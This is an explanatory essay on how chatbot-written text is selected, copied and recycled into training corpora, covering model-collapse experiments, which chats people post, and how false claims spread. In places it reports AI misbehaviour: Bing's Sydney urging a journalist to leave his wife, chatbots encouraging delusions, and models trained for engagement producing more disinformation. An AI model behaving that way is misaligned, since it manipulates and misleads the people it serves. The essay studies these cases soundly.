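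A test of catchiness would require researchers to track chatbot answers through each selection step. They could use the same data to measure Feng and colleagues' two rates, the share of right answers a step keeps (φ) and the share of wrong answers it keeps (ψ), and so find out which steps favour right answers. Each step multiplies the odds that an answer is right by φ/ψ, so a search engine or filter that kept right and wrong answers equally often would leave those odds unchanged, however much it improved the average quality of the writing.

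## The view that text changes mainly in the copying

On both views, the corpus changes because some texts leave more copies than others. A third view gives this selection a smaller role and focuses on what changes when a person or a model learns from a text or rewrites it. Some of its supporters emphasize that rare content disappears by chance, because each model learns from a finite sample. Others emphasize that people and models reshape what they retell in similar ways, so texts grow alike even if every text leaves the same number of copies.

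### How a loop loses rare content

Riis's calculation covered a single round. A word that appears once per batch on average has about a 37% chance of being left out, and a model trained only on that batch can't bring it back. The risk builds up over many rounds. When the word does appear, it may appear once, twice or more, and the next model learns that count as the word's true frequency and writes a new batch from it. So a word that has become more common by luck can become rare again and then vanish.

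The chance that the word has vanished rises to 73% after five batches and 84% after ten. A word ten times as common is almost certain to appear in the first batch but has about an 18% chance of vanishing within ten.

Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe gene variants in a population without selection or mutation. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that words in a self-consuming loop behave like those variants. Researchers who study culture describe neutral copying, in which people copy at random, so each variant's chance of being copied equals its current share.

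If neutral copying goes on long enough, one variant replaces all the others, and each variant's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. Suppose 70% of chatbot answers give the right cause for yellow tomato leaves. The right answer would eventually take over in 70% of such copying loops and die out in the other 30%. Under drift, an answer's chance of survival depends on how common it is at the start, not on whether it is true.

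### Two early experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment on model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of that text, producing an artificial corpus as large as the original. They trained the next model on this corpus and repeated the cycle.

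The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Later models trained on no original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the scores worsened only slightly. Later models wrote more of the sequences the first model rated as most probable, but also some it would never have produced.

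Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, had already separated correctness from variety. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 true logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)". A computer could check every new expression. They ran 50 generations with each of four ways of assembling the training data.

| Training data for each new generation | Loss of variety by generation 50 |
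|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% (reached in generation 39) |
| 90% from the previous training set, 10% new output | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and every model's output | 30% |
| Everything so far, plus a new batch that is 90% output and 10% fresh real data | 22% |

Correctness moved the other way. The share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first model's output and then rose. When the training data was only model output, the share reached 100% by the sixth generation.

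The loop amplified whichever kind of expression had a clear majority at the start, rather than favouring true ones. When Briesch and colleagues started from expressions that were all false, the share of false ones also dipped and then rose to 100%. In five runs from an even mixture, one moved quickly to all true, one quickly to all false, one shifted slowly towards true, and two stayed even.

Drift can explain why the even mixtures had different outcomes, but not why variety disappeared so quickly. If each generation had copied expressions at random from a pool of 10,000, a single expression would have taken about 20,000 generations to replace the rest, but it took only 39.

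Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, probably contributes. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each token as often as its learned probability implies. Briesch and colleagues used 0.8, which raises the odds between any two options to the power of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A 60:40 split then becomes 62:38 after one round and 98:2 after ten, even with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which also favours common forms because it looks for highly probable sequences. Both experiments therefore combined drift with a transmission bias towards common forms.

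### Adding a control group

Further training can change a model whether the new text comes from people or from a machine. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, allowed for this with a matched control. They trained two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each on its own output for five generations. They also trained a second line of models from the same starting point on fresh real text, with the same number of tokens and training steps. They set the temperature to 1 and turned off the settings that exclude improbable tokens.

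For Pythia, the control's perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30, so some of the deterioration came from the extra training rather than model-written text. But by the fifth generation, the self-consuming line's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's. Gemma's control improved with training, and its self-consuming line ended at 1.46 times the control's perplexity. A comparison with the starting model would have overstated the harm from model-written text for Pythia and understated it for Gemma.

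The control isolates the effect of training on model output instead of real text, but it can't separate chance from systematic errors in what the models learn. Gupte and colleagues also trained each line only once and never mixed real text into the self-consuming line, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a web corpus.

Gupte and colleagues were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into features they can interpret one at a time. An autoencoder fitted to the original model described later self-consuming models less and less well. Retraining the autoencoder mostly repaired the fit. In Pythia, though, information that one or two features had captured was now spread over many, which makes a model harder to inspect.

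### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, new model output replaced old data, whereas on the web it mostly adds to what is already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse does not occur when model output accumulates alongside the real data. The paper defined collapse as test error that grows without limit, and listed loss of variety as a related but separate problem.

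Drift removes much less variety when batches of text accumulate than when each batch replaces the last. If variety is measured as the chance that two randomly chosen texts differ, and each batch contains M texts, then each replacement multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/M. When batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up 1/k of the corpus, and adding it multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(Mk²). From the second batch on, the proportional losses are therefore 1/M times 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than 0.645/M. With batches of 100 texts, 100 replacements would leave 37% of the variety, whereas any number of additions would leave more than 99%.

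Accumulation caps drift but only slows a systematic transmission bias. If every model writes text that scores one point higher for enthusiasm than the average of its corpus, then with replacement the average rises by 100 points in 100 rounds. With accumulation, it rises by 1/2 point, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, which adds up to only about 4 points in 100 rounds but has no upper limit. Such a bias may explain why variety fell by about 36% when Briesch and colleagues kept all the old data but added only model output. Variety fell by about 11% when a quarter of each new batch was fresh real data.

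Accumulating model output alongside real data can also cause problems. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed simplified diffusion models, a type that many image generators use. With a fixed amount of real data, adding model output at first raised their upper bound on the error, and lowered it only beyond a threshold. Yunzhen Feng, who led the work on verifiers described above, told Communications of the ACM that careless mixing can slow the gains developers expect from larger models, so that similar performance takes much more data and money.

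Yarin Gal, who worked on the experiment with Wikipedia text, said in the same article that collapse matters but isn't the imminent disaster that some news coverage suggested. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the accumulation study, worried that a loss of rare content could erase text about minority groups first, because it makes up a small part of any corpus. He added that researchers have not studied this well.

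### Looking for neutral copying in real text

If writers copied words neutrally, the list of most popular words would change at a predictable rate. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, tested this on millions of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. They describe the chance of choosing word i as proportional to

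pᵢ^J · e^{βUᵢ}

Here pᵢ is the word's current share, Uᵢ is its usefulness, J measures how strongly people follow the crowd, and β measures how clearly they can see what is useful. Copying is neutral when J is 1 and β is 0. When J is above 1, people conform, choosing common words even more often than those words' shares would imply. Lowering a model's temperature has a similar effect, since a temperature of 0.8 raises the model's own probabilities to the power of 1.25.

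Under neutral copying, the number of new words entering the list of the y most common words each year should grow in proportion to y^0.86. A larger exponent suggests conformity, and a smaller one suggests a preference for novelty. The exponent was 1.15 before 2023 and 0.97 in 2023–2024, which suggests modest conformity in both periods. Turnover among the top words rose sharply after 2023, and vocabulary grew faster than earlier trends predicted. Bentley and colleagues conclude that language models don't appear to have reduced the variety of words in these abstracts so far.

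This is weak evidence about collapse, because human authors chose what to submit and the data cover only two years after chatbots became popular. Bentley and colleagues also caution that totals like these can't be used to infer how individuals choose their words. Still, the abstracts don't fit the simple claim that chatbots have already narrowed the language.

### Retellers who rebuild the text

In *Explaining Culture* (1996), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people usually reconstruct a story rather than copy it. They work out what the teller meant, remember some of it and later build their own version, filling the gaps with whatever seems natural. Because people's minds and circumstances are alike in many ways, their changes tend to go in the same direction, so versions of a story converge on certain forms, which Sperber called attractors. He took this convergence, known as cultural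 attraction, as a reason to doubt that ideas are replicators.

This can happen even when no version is copied more than another. If every text leaves exactly one copy, w is the same for all of them, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from the transmission term.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish made a similar idea precise in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). In iterated learning, each learner sees examples from the previous learner, forms a belief and produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that learners share a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible beliefs before seeing any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks a belief at random according to the updated probabilities. Over many learners, the chance that a learner holds a given belief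 approaches that belief's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

To see why, suppose learners already hold each belief with probability P(h). The examples d that they produce then occur with the probability P(d) that the next learners expect. Averaging the next learners' updated beliefs over those examples gives

Σ P(h|d) · P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The beliefs stay at the prior once they get there. From any other starting point they move towards it, provided that the examples are noisy enough for any belief to lead eventually to any other.

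Suppose gardeners start out thinking there is an 80% chance that yellow leaves are usually caused by overwatering and a 20% chance that they are usually caused by poor soil. The first gardener, however, is certain that the cause is poor soil. Each later gardener hears about one plant from the previous gardener, and the story fits the previous gardener's belief nine times in ten. The chance that a gardener blames overwatering is 37% for the second, 57% for the third and 74% for the fifth, and it eventually settles at 80%.

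Nobody in this chain examines a plant, so a true belief survives only to the extent that the learners were already inclined to hold it. Even if poor soil were the usual cause, the chain would still end with four gardeners in five blaming water.

The result also depends on how learners decide. If gardeners always adopted whichever cause seemed more probable after the story, their prior would have no lasting effect in this example, and half of them would end up blaming each cause. With a prior of 95% instead of 80%, no single story could change their minds, and every gardener from the second on would blame water.

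### Chatbots as retellers

Language models can replace the human retellers in such chains. In *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT repeatedly summarise stories from earlier studies with people. It tended to keep the same kinds of content that people keep: negative, social and threatening information, details that fit gender stereotypes, and things that clash with common sense about living creatures.

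Supporters of the memetic view expect these features, among others, to make a story catchy. Their survival counts as selection if the unit is a single detail, because threatening details leave more copies than others. If the unit is the whole story, each story produces one new version, so the change is all transmission. The natural unit for a training corpus is the document, so a chatbot that keeps the alarming parts of an article it summarises shows a transmission bias.

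Chains show attraction when texts that start far apart end up close together. Jérémy Perez and colleagues looked for this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) by tracking properties such as toxicity and length. Attraction was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. A model's habits therefore affect the text more when the model is asked to continue a story than when it is asked to rephrase a sentence.

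Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied the more restricted task in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They took the opening sentences of 450 documents (book texts, film scripts and news stories) and had four language models rephrase each one 50 times, giving the model only its latest version at each step. When the models always chose the most probable next token, most chains soon began repeating one sentence or cycling through a few. Given "We begin with a prologue", Alibaba's Qwen2.5 alternated between "begin" and "start". Meta's Llama 3.1 changed the subject of the sentence and then alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

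When the models sampled their words with some randomness, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Longer openings also tended to produce more variants, though only weakly for film scripts. Geng and colleagues then tested whole paragraphs with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often recurred. Some sentences also recurred when GPT-4o-mini alternated with another company's model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

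A loop by itself is weak evidence of attraction, because any rule that always turns the same sentence into the same new one must eventually repeat itself if the number of possible sentences is finite. How soon the loops appeared and the fact that they differed between models are more informative, and suggest that the end point depends on the tendencies of the model doing the rewriting. Geng and colleagues also note that, mathematically, applying the same rewriting process to two collections of text can never make them easier to tell apart. The collections may still stay different for ever if they end up in separate loops.

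The *Mind Viruses* experiments fit this account too, since most themes in the evolved messages were about as common in messages the same model wrote without selection.

### Genetic tools for a biased copier

Yoon and colleagues borrowed a second model from genetics to describe a loop in which the average trait moves steadily in one direction. They studied images rather than text, training the image generator Stable Diffusion in each of six rounds on the pictures from the round before. The outcome depended mainly on the guidance scale, which controls how strictly a picture follows its text prompt. The pictures became blurred at a low setting and developed harsh colours and repeated patterns at a high one.

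The trait they modelled was the amount of fine detail. As with height in animals, they divided its variance into a heritable part, σ_G², and a part due to other influences, σ_E². In the model, only a slice of each generation becomes parents, and the average trait μ changes according to the breeder's equation:

μ_next − μ = h² · (μ_parents − μ)

Here h² is heritability, the share of the total variance that is heritable. If the parents average 10 points above the population and h² is 0.3, the next generation will average 3 points above it. The model also sets the heritable variance of each new generation equal to the total variance among the chosen parents.

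For the high guidance setting, Yoon and colleagues let only the most detailed 5% of pictures become parents. Under their formulas, the average eventually rises by about 0.31 σ_E every round, while the total variance settles at about 1.16 σ_E². Under pure drift, by contrast, variety would shrink towards zero and the average would not tend to move in any particular direction.

In the experiment, the generator made one picture for each prompt, and all of them went into the next round, including the 95% that the equations discard. The "selection" in the equations represents the generator's tendency to add detail whenever it copies, which is a transmission bias. Yoon and colleagues also used a different slice for each guidance setting to reproduce the measured curves, so the close match is better as a description of what happened than as a test of the theory.

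Their other results fit the calculation above for a biased copier. The pictures still deteriorated when the researchers let the data accumulate. Even with 90% real pictures in every round, the error score doubled in six rounds. Language models may be more robust, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that old data will cancel out a consistent bias.

### What each view predicts

If selection causes most of the change in text, the texts that pass a step should differ from those that don't. If copying causes most of it, the two groups should be much alike, and the change should appear between a text and its rewritten version, or between a corpus and the output of a model trained on it.

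| Step | The catchiest text wins | The better text wins | Text changes mainly in the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | People post surprising or emotional answers more often than plain ones of equal accuracy | People post right answers more often than wrong ones | Posted and unposted answers are alike, except where people edit them |
| Spread | Catchiness predicts sharing, even among equally accurate claims | Accurate claims spread further than false ones | Luck decides much of what spreads, and retold versions converge |
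| Crawling | Catchy pages attract more links, so crawlers collect more of them | Crawlers collect a larger share of accurate pages than of inaccurate ones | Collected and missed pages have similar traits |
| Filtering | Filters that learn from popular text pass on its catchiness | Filters keep a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones | Filters alter traits less than rewriting does |
| Code | Reviewers accept code that looks impressive, whether or not it works | Tests and reviewers keep faulty code out | Accepted and rejected code show the same model habits |
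| Inheritance | The next model writes catchier text because its corpus is catchier | The next model is more accurate because its corpus is | The next model loses rare forms and exaggerates common ones, whatever the filters kept |

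## Which chatbot answers people post in public

Most chatbot answers are never posted in public. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's consumer plans alone received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Measuring how far the posted answers differ from the rest requires access to the rest, and for ChatGPT only OpenAI has that.

### What people ask in private

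Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. About 29% asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice. By mid-2025, requests for information and for help with writing each made up 24%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

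OpenAI's later figures change these proportions, but private use looks no more unusual than before. The share of work-related messages continued to fall until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that images and other media made up 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

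A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. He collected his examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think these sources made the ranking unrepresentative.

In their own data, though, they classified what users wanted, not how ChatGPT replied, so a recipe request that got a bizarre answer still counts as a recipe. The baseline can show that people post chats about unusual subjects, but not how often the answers are unusual.

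### What the shared collections contain

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from five chatbots by searching the Internet Archive for the web addresses that chatbots create when a user shares a conversation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to donate their private chat histories, and named the collection InVivoGPT. Much research on chatbot use uses two older collections, ShareGPT and WildChat.

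| Collection | How a conversation gets in | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | The user sends it to a public site through a browser extension | 3.5 |
| ShareChat (ChatGPT only) | The user creates a share link, which the Internet Archive preserves | 5.3 |
| WildChat | The user agrees to public logging beforehand, in return for free access | 1.7 |
| InVivoGPT | The user donates a private history to researchers | 6.0 |

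Yan and colleagues sorted user messages into the same 24 categories that Chatterji and colleagues used. Requests for information made up 34.2% of messages in the shared ChatGPT conversations, and writing made up 10.6%. In the private use that Chatterji and colleagues studied, information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. People therefore seem to share factual chats more readily than writing help. A likely reason is that a fact is the same for everyone, whereas a reworded email matters only to the person sending it, and they will send the email rather than the chat. The comparison is rough, because the two teams sorted messages with different language models and covered different periods. Yan and colleagues also counted every message in a conversation, which gave long chats more weight.

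Shared conversations contain less toxic text than other collections of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of chatbot turns in ShareChat, against 5.18% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues suggest that people share what they consider appropriate or valuable. The lower rate is evidence against the idea that people mainly share chatbots at their worst, but a toxicity detector looks for things like insults and obscenity, so it would not flag a chatbot that politely claimed to be alive.

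WildChat is also a poor stand-in for private use. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that its free access may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that the Washington Post classified 458 WildChat queries and found that 21% were creative writing and role play. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, role play, games and all requests for new letters or stories together make up roughly a tenth of messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded WildChat data from September 2024 onwards because of large spikes in non-conversational activity.

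The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Shared ChatGPT conversations are about three times as long as WildChat's, but slightly shorter than the private ones donated to Karnam and colleagues. That study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so its donors probably chat more than most. Neither comparison establishes whether people tend to share their longest chats.

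In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to guess which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. With two collections, random guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 86% of the time for ShareGPT and WildChat, and 83% after the researchers matched the two on topic, task, length and how users followed up. For ShareGPT and ShareChat, it was right 87% of the time. Two collections of shared chats were therefore about as easy to tell apart as a shared collection and one whose chats nobody had selected. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that the differences between ShareChat and WildChat reflect geography and model version as well as collection method.

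The Washington Post later analysed 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. As quoted by Slashdot, it concluded that users were overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship, not productivity. The Post was treating people who share chats as typical users. It also acknowledged that some of them may not have known their conversations would be publicly preserved, in which case they didn't mean to post them in public.

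No published study appears to have directly compared the answers people posted with the answers the same people kept to themselves. Karnam and colleagues could have done this, because they offered donors an extra dollar for the list of chats the donors had shared. Instead, they studied how each person's use changed over time. They have promised to delete the data within three years of finishing the project.

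### Reddit threads and screenshots

People choose more deliberately when they post on a forum than when they create a link, because they are addressing an audience. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2024), in *Interrogating AI*, read a random sample of 372 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between the chatbot's release and 9 January 2023. In 201 posts (54%), users were playing with ChatGPT by joking, tricking it or testing its limits. Only 47 (13%) concerned practical use, including three in which the user had asked it a question about a field of knowledge. The remaining posts discussed the technology itself.

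The gap between 54% and the 0.4% for games and role play in private can't be taken at face value, because "playful" is a much broader category, everyone was new to ChatGPT in those weeks, and a forum about a chatbot attracts people who find chatbots interesting. The researchers first sampled the 200 posts with the most comments, but found them repetitive and skewed towards controversial issues, so they switched to a random sample. This suggests that even among public posts, the most discussed weren't typical.

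On Weibo, a large Chinese social network, a chatbot called Comment Robert replies to randomly chosen posts. Users complain that it answers with whatever it comes up with first. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) reports that more than 390,000 people have joined the Robert Victims Alliance, a community for sharing screenshots of its replies. Members would have hardly anything to share if the chatbot always replied sensibly.

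When users ask the chatbot Grok a question in a public thread, its answer appears there before anyone has read it, so nobody chooses which answers to post. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects such exchanges along with their likes and reposts. These answers are closer to an unfiltered sample than those people choose to share, although users still decide which questions to ask in public.

### Why a strange answer has better odds

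A gardener who gets the right answer about yellow tomato leaves has little to talk about, because she half expected it and the same advice is already on plenty of gardening sites. If the chatbot declared its love for her while discussing tomatoes, she would have something surprising to tell her friends.

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied the same kind of choice by looking at which of nearly 7,000 New York Times articles reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach it, and sad ones were less likely. Berger and Milkman's explanation was that awe and anger arouse people to act, whereas sadness leaves them passive. The pattern held after they controlled for how surprising, interesting and useful each article was, all of which also raised its chance of making the list.

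These were edited newspaper articles, so the result applies to chatbot answers only by analogy. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, and useful articles did better than useless ones, so a brilliant poem or a clever fix for a broken boiler should have a good chance of being posted, as well as misbehaviour. An ordinary correct answer is useful but has little else that would make people post it.

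Even a rare kind of answer can become conspicuous in this way. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 replies is bizarre, and that people post half of the bizarre replies but only one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million replies, people would post 50 bizarre ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so bizarre replies would make up nearly 5% of what they post. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often replies are bizarre or how much more likely people are to post them.

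Readers can't work out how often a chatbot gives bizarre replies from the share of posted replies that are bizarre. If 1 in 1,000 replies were bizarre and each was only 50 times as likely to be posted, the posted share would again be nearly 5%, although the chatbot would be misbehaving ten times as often as before. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a real example of this problem. In the summer of 2025, newspapers published many reports of chatbots that had encouraged users' delusions, some with shocking transcripts, but little was known about how chatbots were behaving across hundreds of millions of users.

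### Sydney

Sydney, the Bing persona that Sahoo cites, appeared in February 2023, when Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers. Milička and Bednářová (*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, 2026) think it arose more or less by accident from long, strange standing instructions, probably combined with imperfect training and a badly chosen method of picking words.

In the best-known conversation, which lasted about two hours, Sydney told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It said that most people found what they were looking for within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

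Roose's conversation was unusually long, which put it in the small part of Bing's use where the chatbot was most likely to go wrong. As a journalist, he had a professional reason to publish it, and other journalists and bloggers then quoted it, leaving a great many public copies. Most conversations left none, because someone who asked Bing for a restaurant's opening hours had no reason to share the answer. Milička and Bednářová trace Sydney's words through social networks, blogs and the press, but they don't count the coverage, so any figure for how overrepresented the conversation is would be a guess.

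### Misbehaviour and the comments around it

Much of this coverage was critical. Roose's headline said the conversation had left him deeply unsettled. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a collection of examples with a title calling Bing's chatbot "blatantly, aggressively misaligned", meaning that it acted against its makers' intentions.

Such criticism might matter for a later model because it changes the text from which the model learns to predict the reply. An article that presents a threatening reply as a failure links the threat with people's disapproval and with articles about faulty chatbots, whereas a bare transcript links it only with a conversation between a user and an AI, which is the situation the later model will be in. Experiments on trained models would have to test whether they learn this difference.

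A chatbot's reply and the comments on it can be separated in a corpus. The New York Times put the full transcript of Roose's conversation on a separate page from his column, and a corpus normally treats separate pages as separate documents, so the transcript may appear without the column. When a reply is posted as a screenshot, a text-only crawl doesn't capture its words unless somebody has transcribed them, so readers' complaints may enter a corpus without the reply.

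The reaction is not always disapproving. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined how online communities responded when members posted harmful output from companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner. Humour and entertainment was the most prominent theme, covering more than a quarter of the topics in the responses. In one case the chatbot had produced a sexual fantasy about a minor, and the replies with the most votes were jokes and praise for the app. If surrounding text affects what a model learns, replies like these would tend to reinforce the harmful behaviour.

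### AI text that nobody labels

Share links, screenshots and news stories all present their text as a chatbot's words. People also publish product pages, reviews and posts that a chatbot wrote or edited, without saying so. Nobody has measured how much more of this undisclosed text there is, but writing made up about a quarter of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, or roughly 600 million a day. If one in 1,000 of those messages led to a public page, which is a guess, that would be 600,000 pages a day. Yan and colleagues found about 103,000 shared ChatGPT conversations from more than two years in the Internet Archive, which misses many share links. Pew's finding that a tenth of recent web pages show significant signs of AI authorship also suggests that there is a lot of undisclosed text, since few of those pages can be chatbot transcripts.

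So much unremarkable text would dilute the bizarre replies, but they could still be overrepresented. Suppose that in the example above people published 99 ordinary, unlabelled texts for every reply they labelled as a chatbot's. The bizarre share would drop from nearly 5% to about 1 in 2,000, which is still almost five times the rate at which the chatbot produced such replies.

In about two thirds of the writing requests in Chatterji and colleagues' data, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text. If a gardener has a chatbot polish her review of a watering can, the published review gives her own opinion in a style closer to the chatbot's. The style changes in the copying, so this happens even if she publishes every review she writes.

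When people do choose among drafts, they keep what is useful to them. A shop owner will throw out a product description that insults her customers or begins with a chatbot's apology, so the answers people post should contain less open misbehaviour than chatbots produce. She will probably also correct a wrong size, because customers would return the goods. She has less reason to correct a claim that a watering can will last a lifetime, because the claim helps sell it. If that claim reaches a corpus, it will look like ordinary shop text, with no comment pointing out that a chatbot made it up.

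## Whether catchy machine-made claims spread further than accurate ones

Readers decide whether to pass on a public answer. They favour catchy claims on the memetic view and accurate ones on the curation view. The best-known study of how truth affects spread predates chatbots, so it shows how people spread claims that mostly came from other people.

### True and false rumours on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed rumours on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They began with the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another at least 95% of the time. They then found replies that linked to a fact-checker's website and traced each one back to the tweet it answered. This gave them about 126,000 cascades. A cascade is an original tweet plus the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it, so ten people who independently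 tweet the same rumour start ten cascades.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories on Twitter rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-story retweet cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Automated accounts sped up true and false news equally, so the researchers attribute the difference to human choices.

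Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false news spreads because it is new to people. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of the rumours each user had retweeted with those of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours were more novel than true ones. Replies to them also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Disgust had helped urban legends spread too. But they don't claim that novelty causes retweets, and their comparison doesn't show whether an equally surprising true story would have spread as widely.

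The false cascades also seemed to have a different shape, with longer chains from person to person. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that this difference disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. Stanford News (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, the pattern of spread did not show which was false. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

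A story that is modestly more infectious can reach far more people. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts an average of 0.5 others to share it. The average cascade then contains 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 people. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each person who shares it prompts an average of 0.85 others, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly 7 people.

These results are evidence that readers don't favour accurate claims, at least for contested news. They don't cover most true statements, because fact-checkers rarely investigate claims that nobody doubts, such as a museum's opening hours.

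For a training corpus, it may also be better to count a rumour's separate cascades than to measure their size, because a retweet repeats somebody else's words, while people who start separate cascades may each write their own version. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades.

### AI-made falsehoods on X

On Twitter, now called X, users can write Community Notes to correct misleading posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if users with differing views rate it as helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to read the notes and label a post as AI-made if a note said so. About 7% of the posts received this label.

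On average, the AI-made posts got 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Much of the gap in likes came from differences in subject, media and the accounts that posted them. After allowing for these differences, the AI-made posts still got 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views.

The AI-made posts spread further but were less convincing. The language model rated 77% of them as low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. Across the whole sample, less believable posts also tended to get more likes and views. Many people may share an absurd fake because it is funny. Nearly a fifth of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, almost twice the share among the other posts. The believability ratings came from the model rather than X's users, but three human coders mostly agreed with it when they compared pairs of posts.

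The study is mainly about images. Of the AI-made posts, 87% had a picture or video attached, compared with 70% of the others, and the estimates above cover all media. The method also probably misses a lot of AI-written text, because someone who writes a note can point out a hand with six fingers but may not realise that a chatbot wrote the caption. Every post in the sample was misleading, so Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-made falsehoods only with other falsehoods, not with accurate posts. The findings fit the memetic view, but mainly for pictures, which a text corpus leaves out.

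There is less evidence that AI help makes writing more successful with the public. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to AI changed what people wrote but not how their petitions fared. If AI changes the writing without changing how readers respond, the change comes from the copying rather than from selection by readers.

### Training a model to win an audience

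Companies and influencers can also use audience reactions to train the model that writes their posts. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories.

For the social media task, a model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty users with different biographies, who each chose between the two posts. El and Zou trained the writing model on whichever post most users preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' comments on both posts. El and Zou rewarded only popularity, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

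El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new articles, using GPT-4o to check each post against its article for disinformation. In the second version, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, which is the 7.5% "engagement boost" in the paper's summary. The share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, an increase of 188.6% according to the summary. In one example, an article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

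That is the most striking of several results. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area, instead of by a biography.

| Model and what it learned from | Simulated users | Wins against the untrained model | Change in share of posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts | Biographies | 55.4% | +139% |
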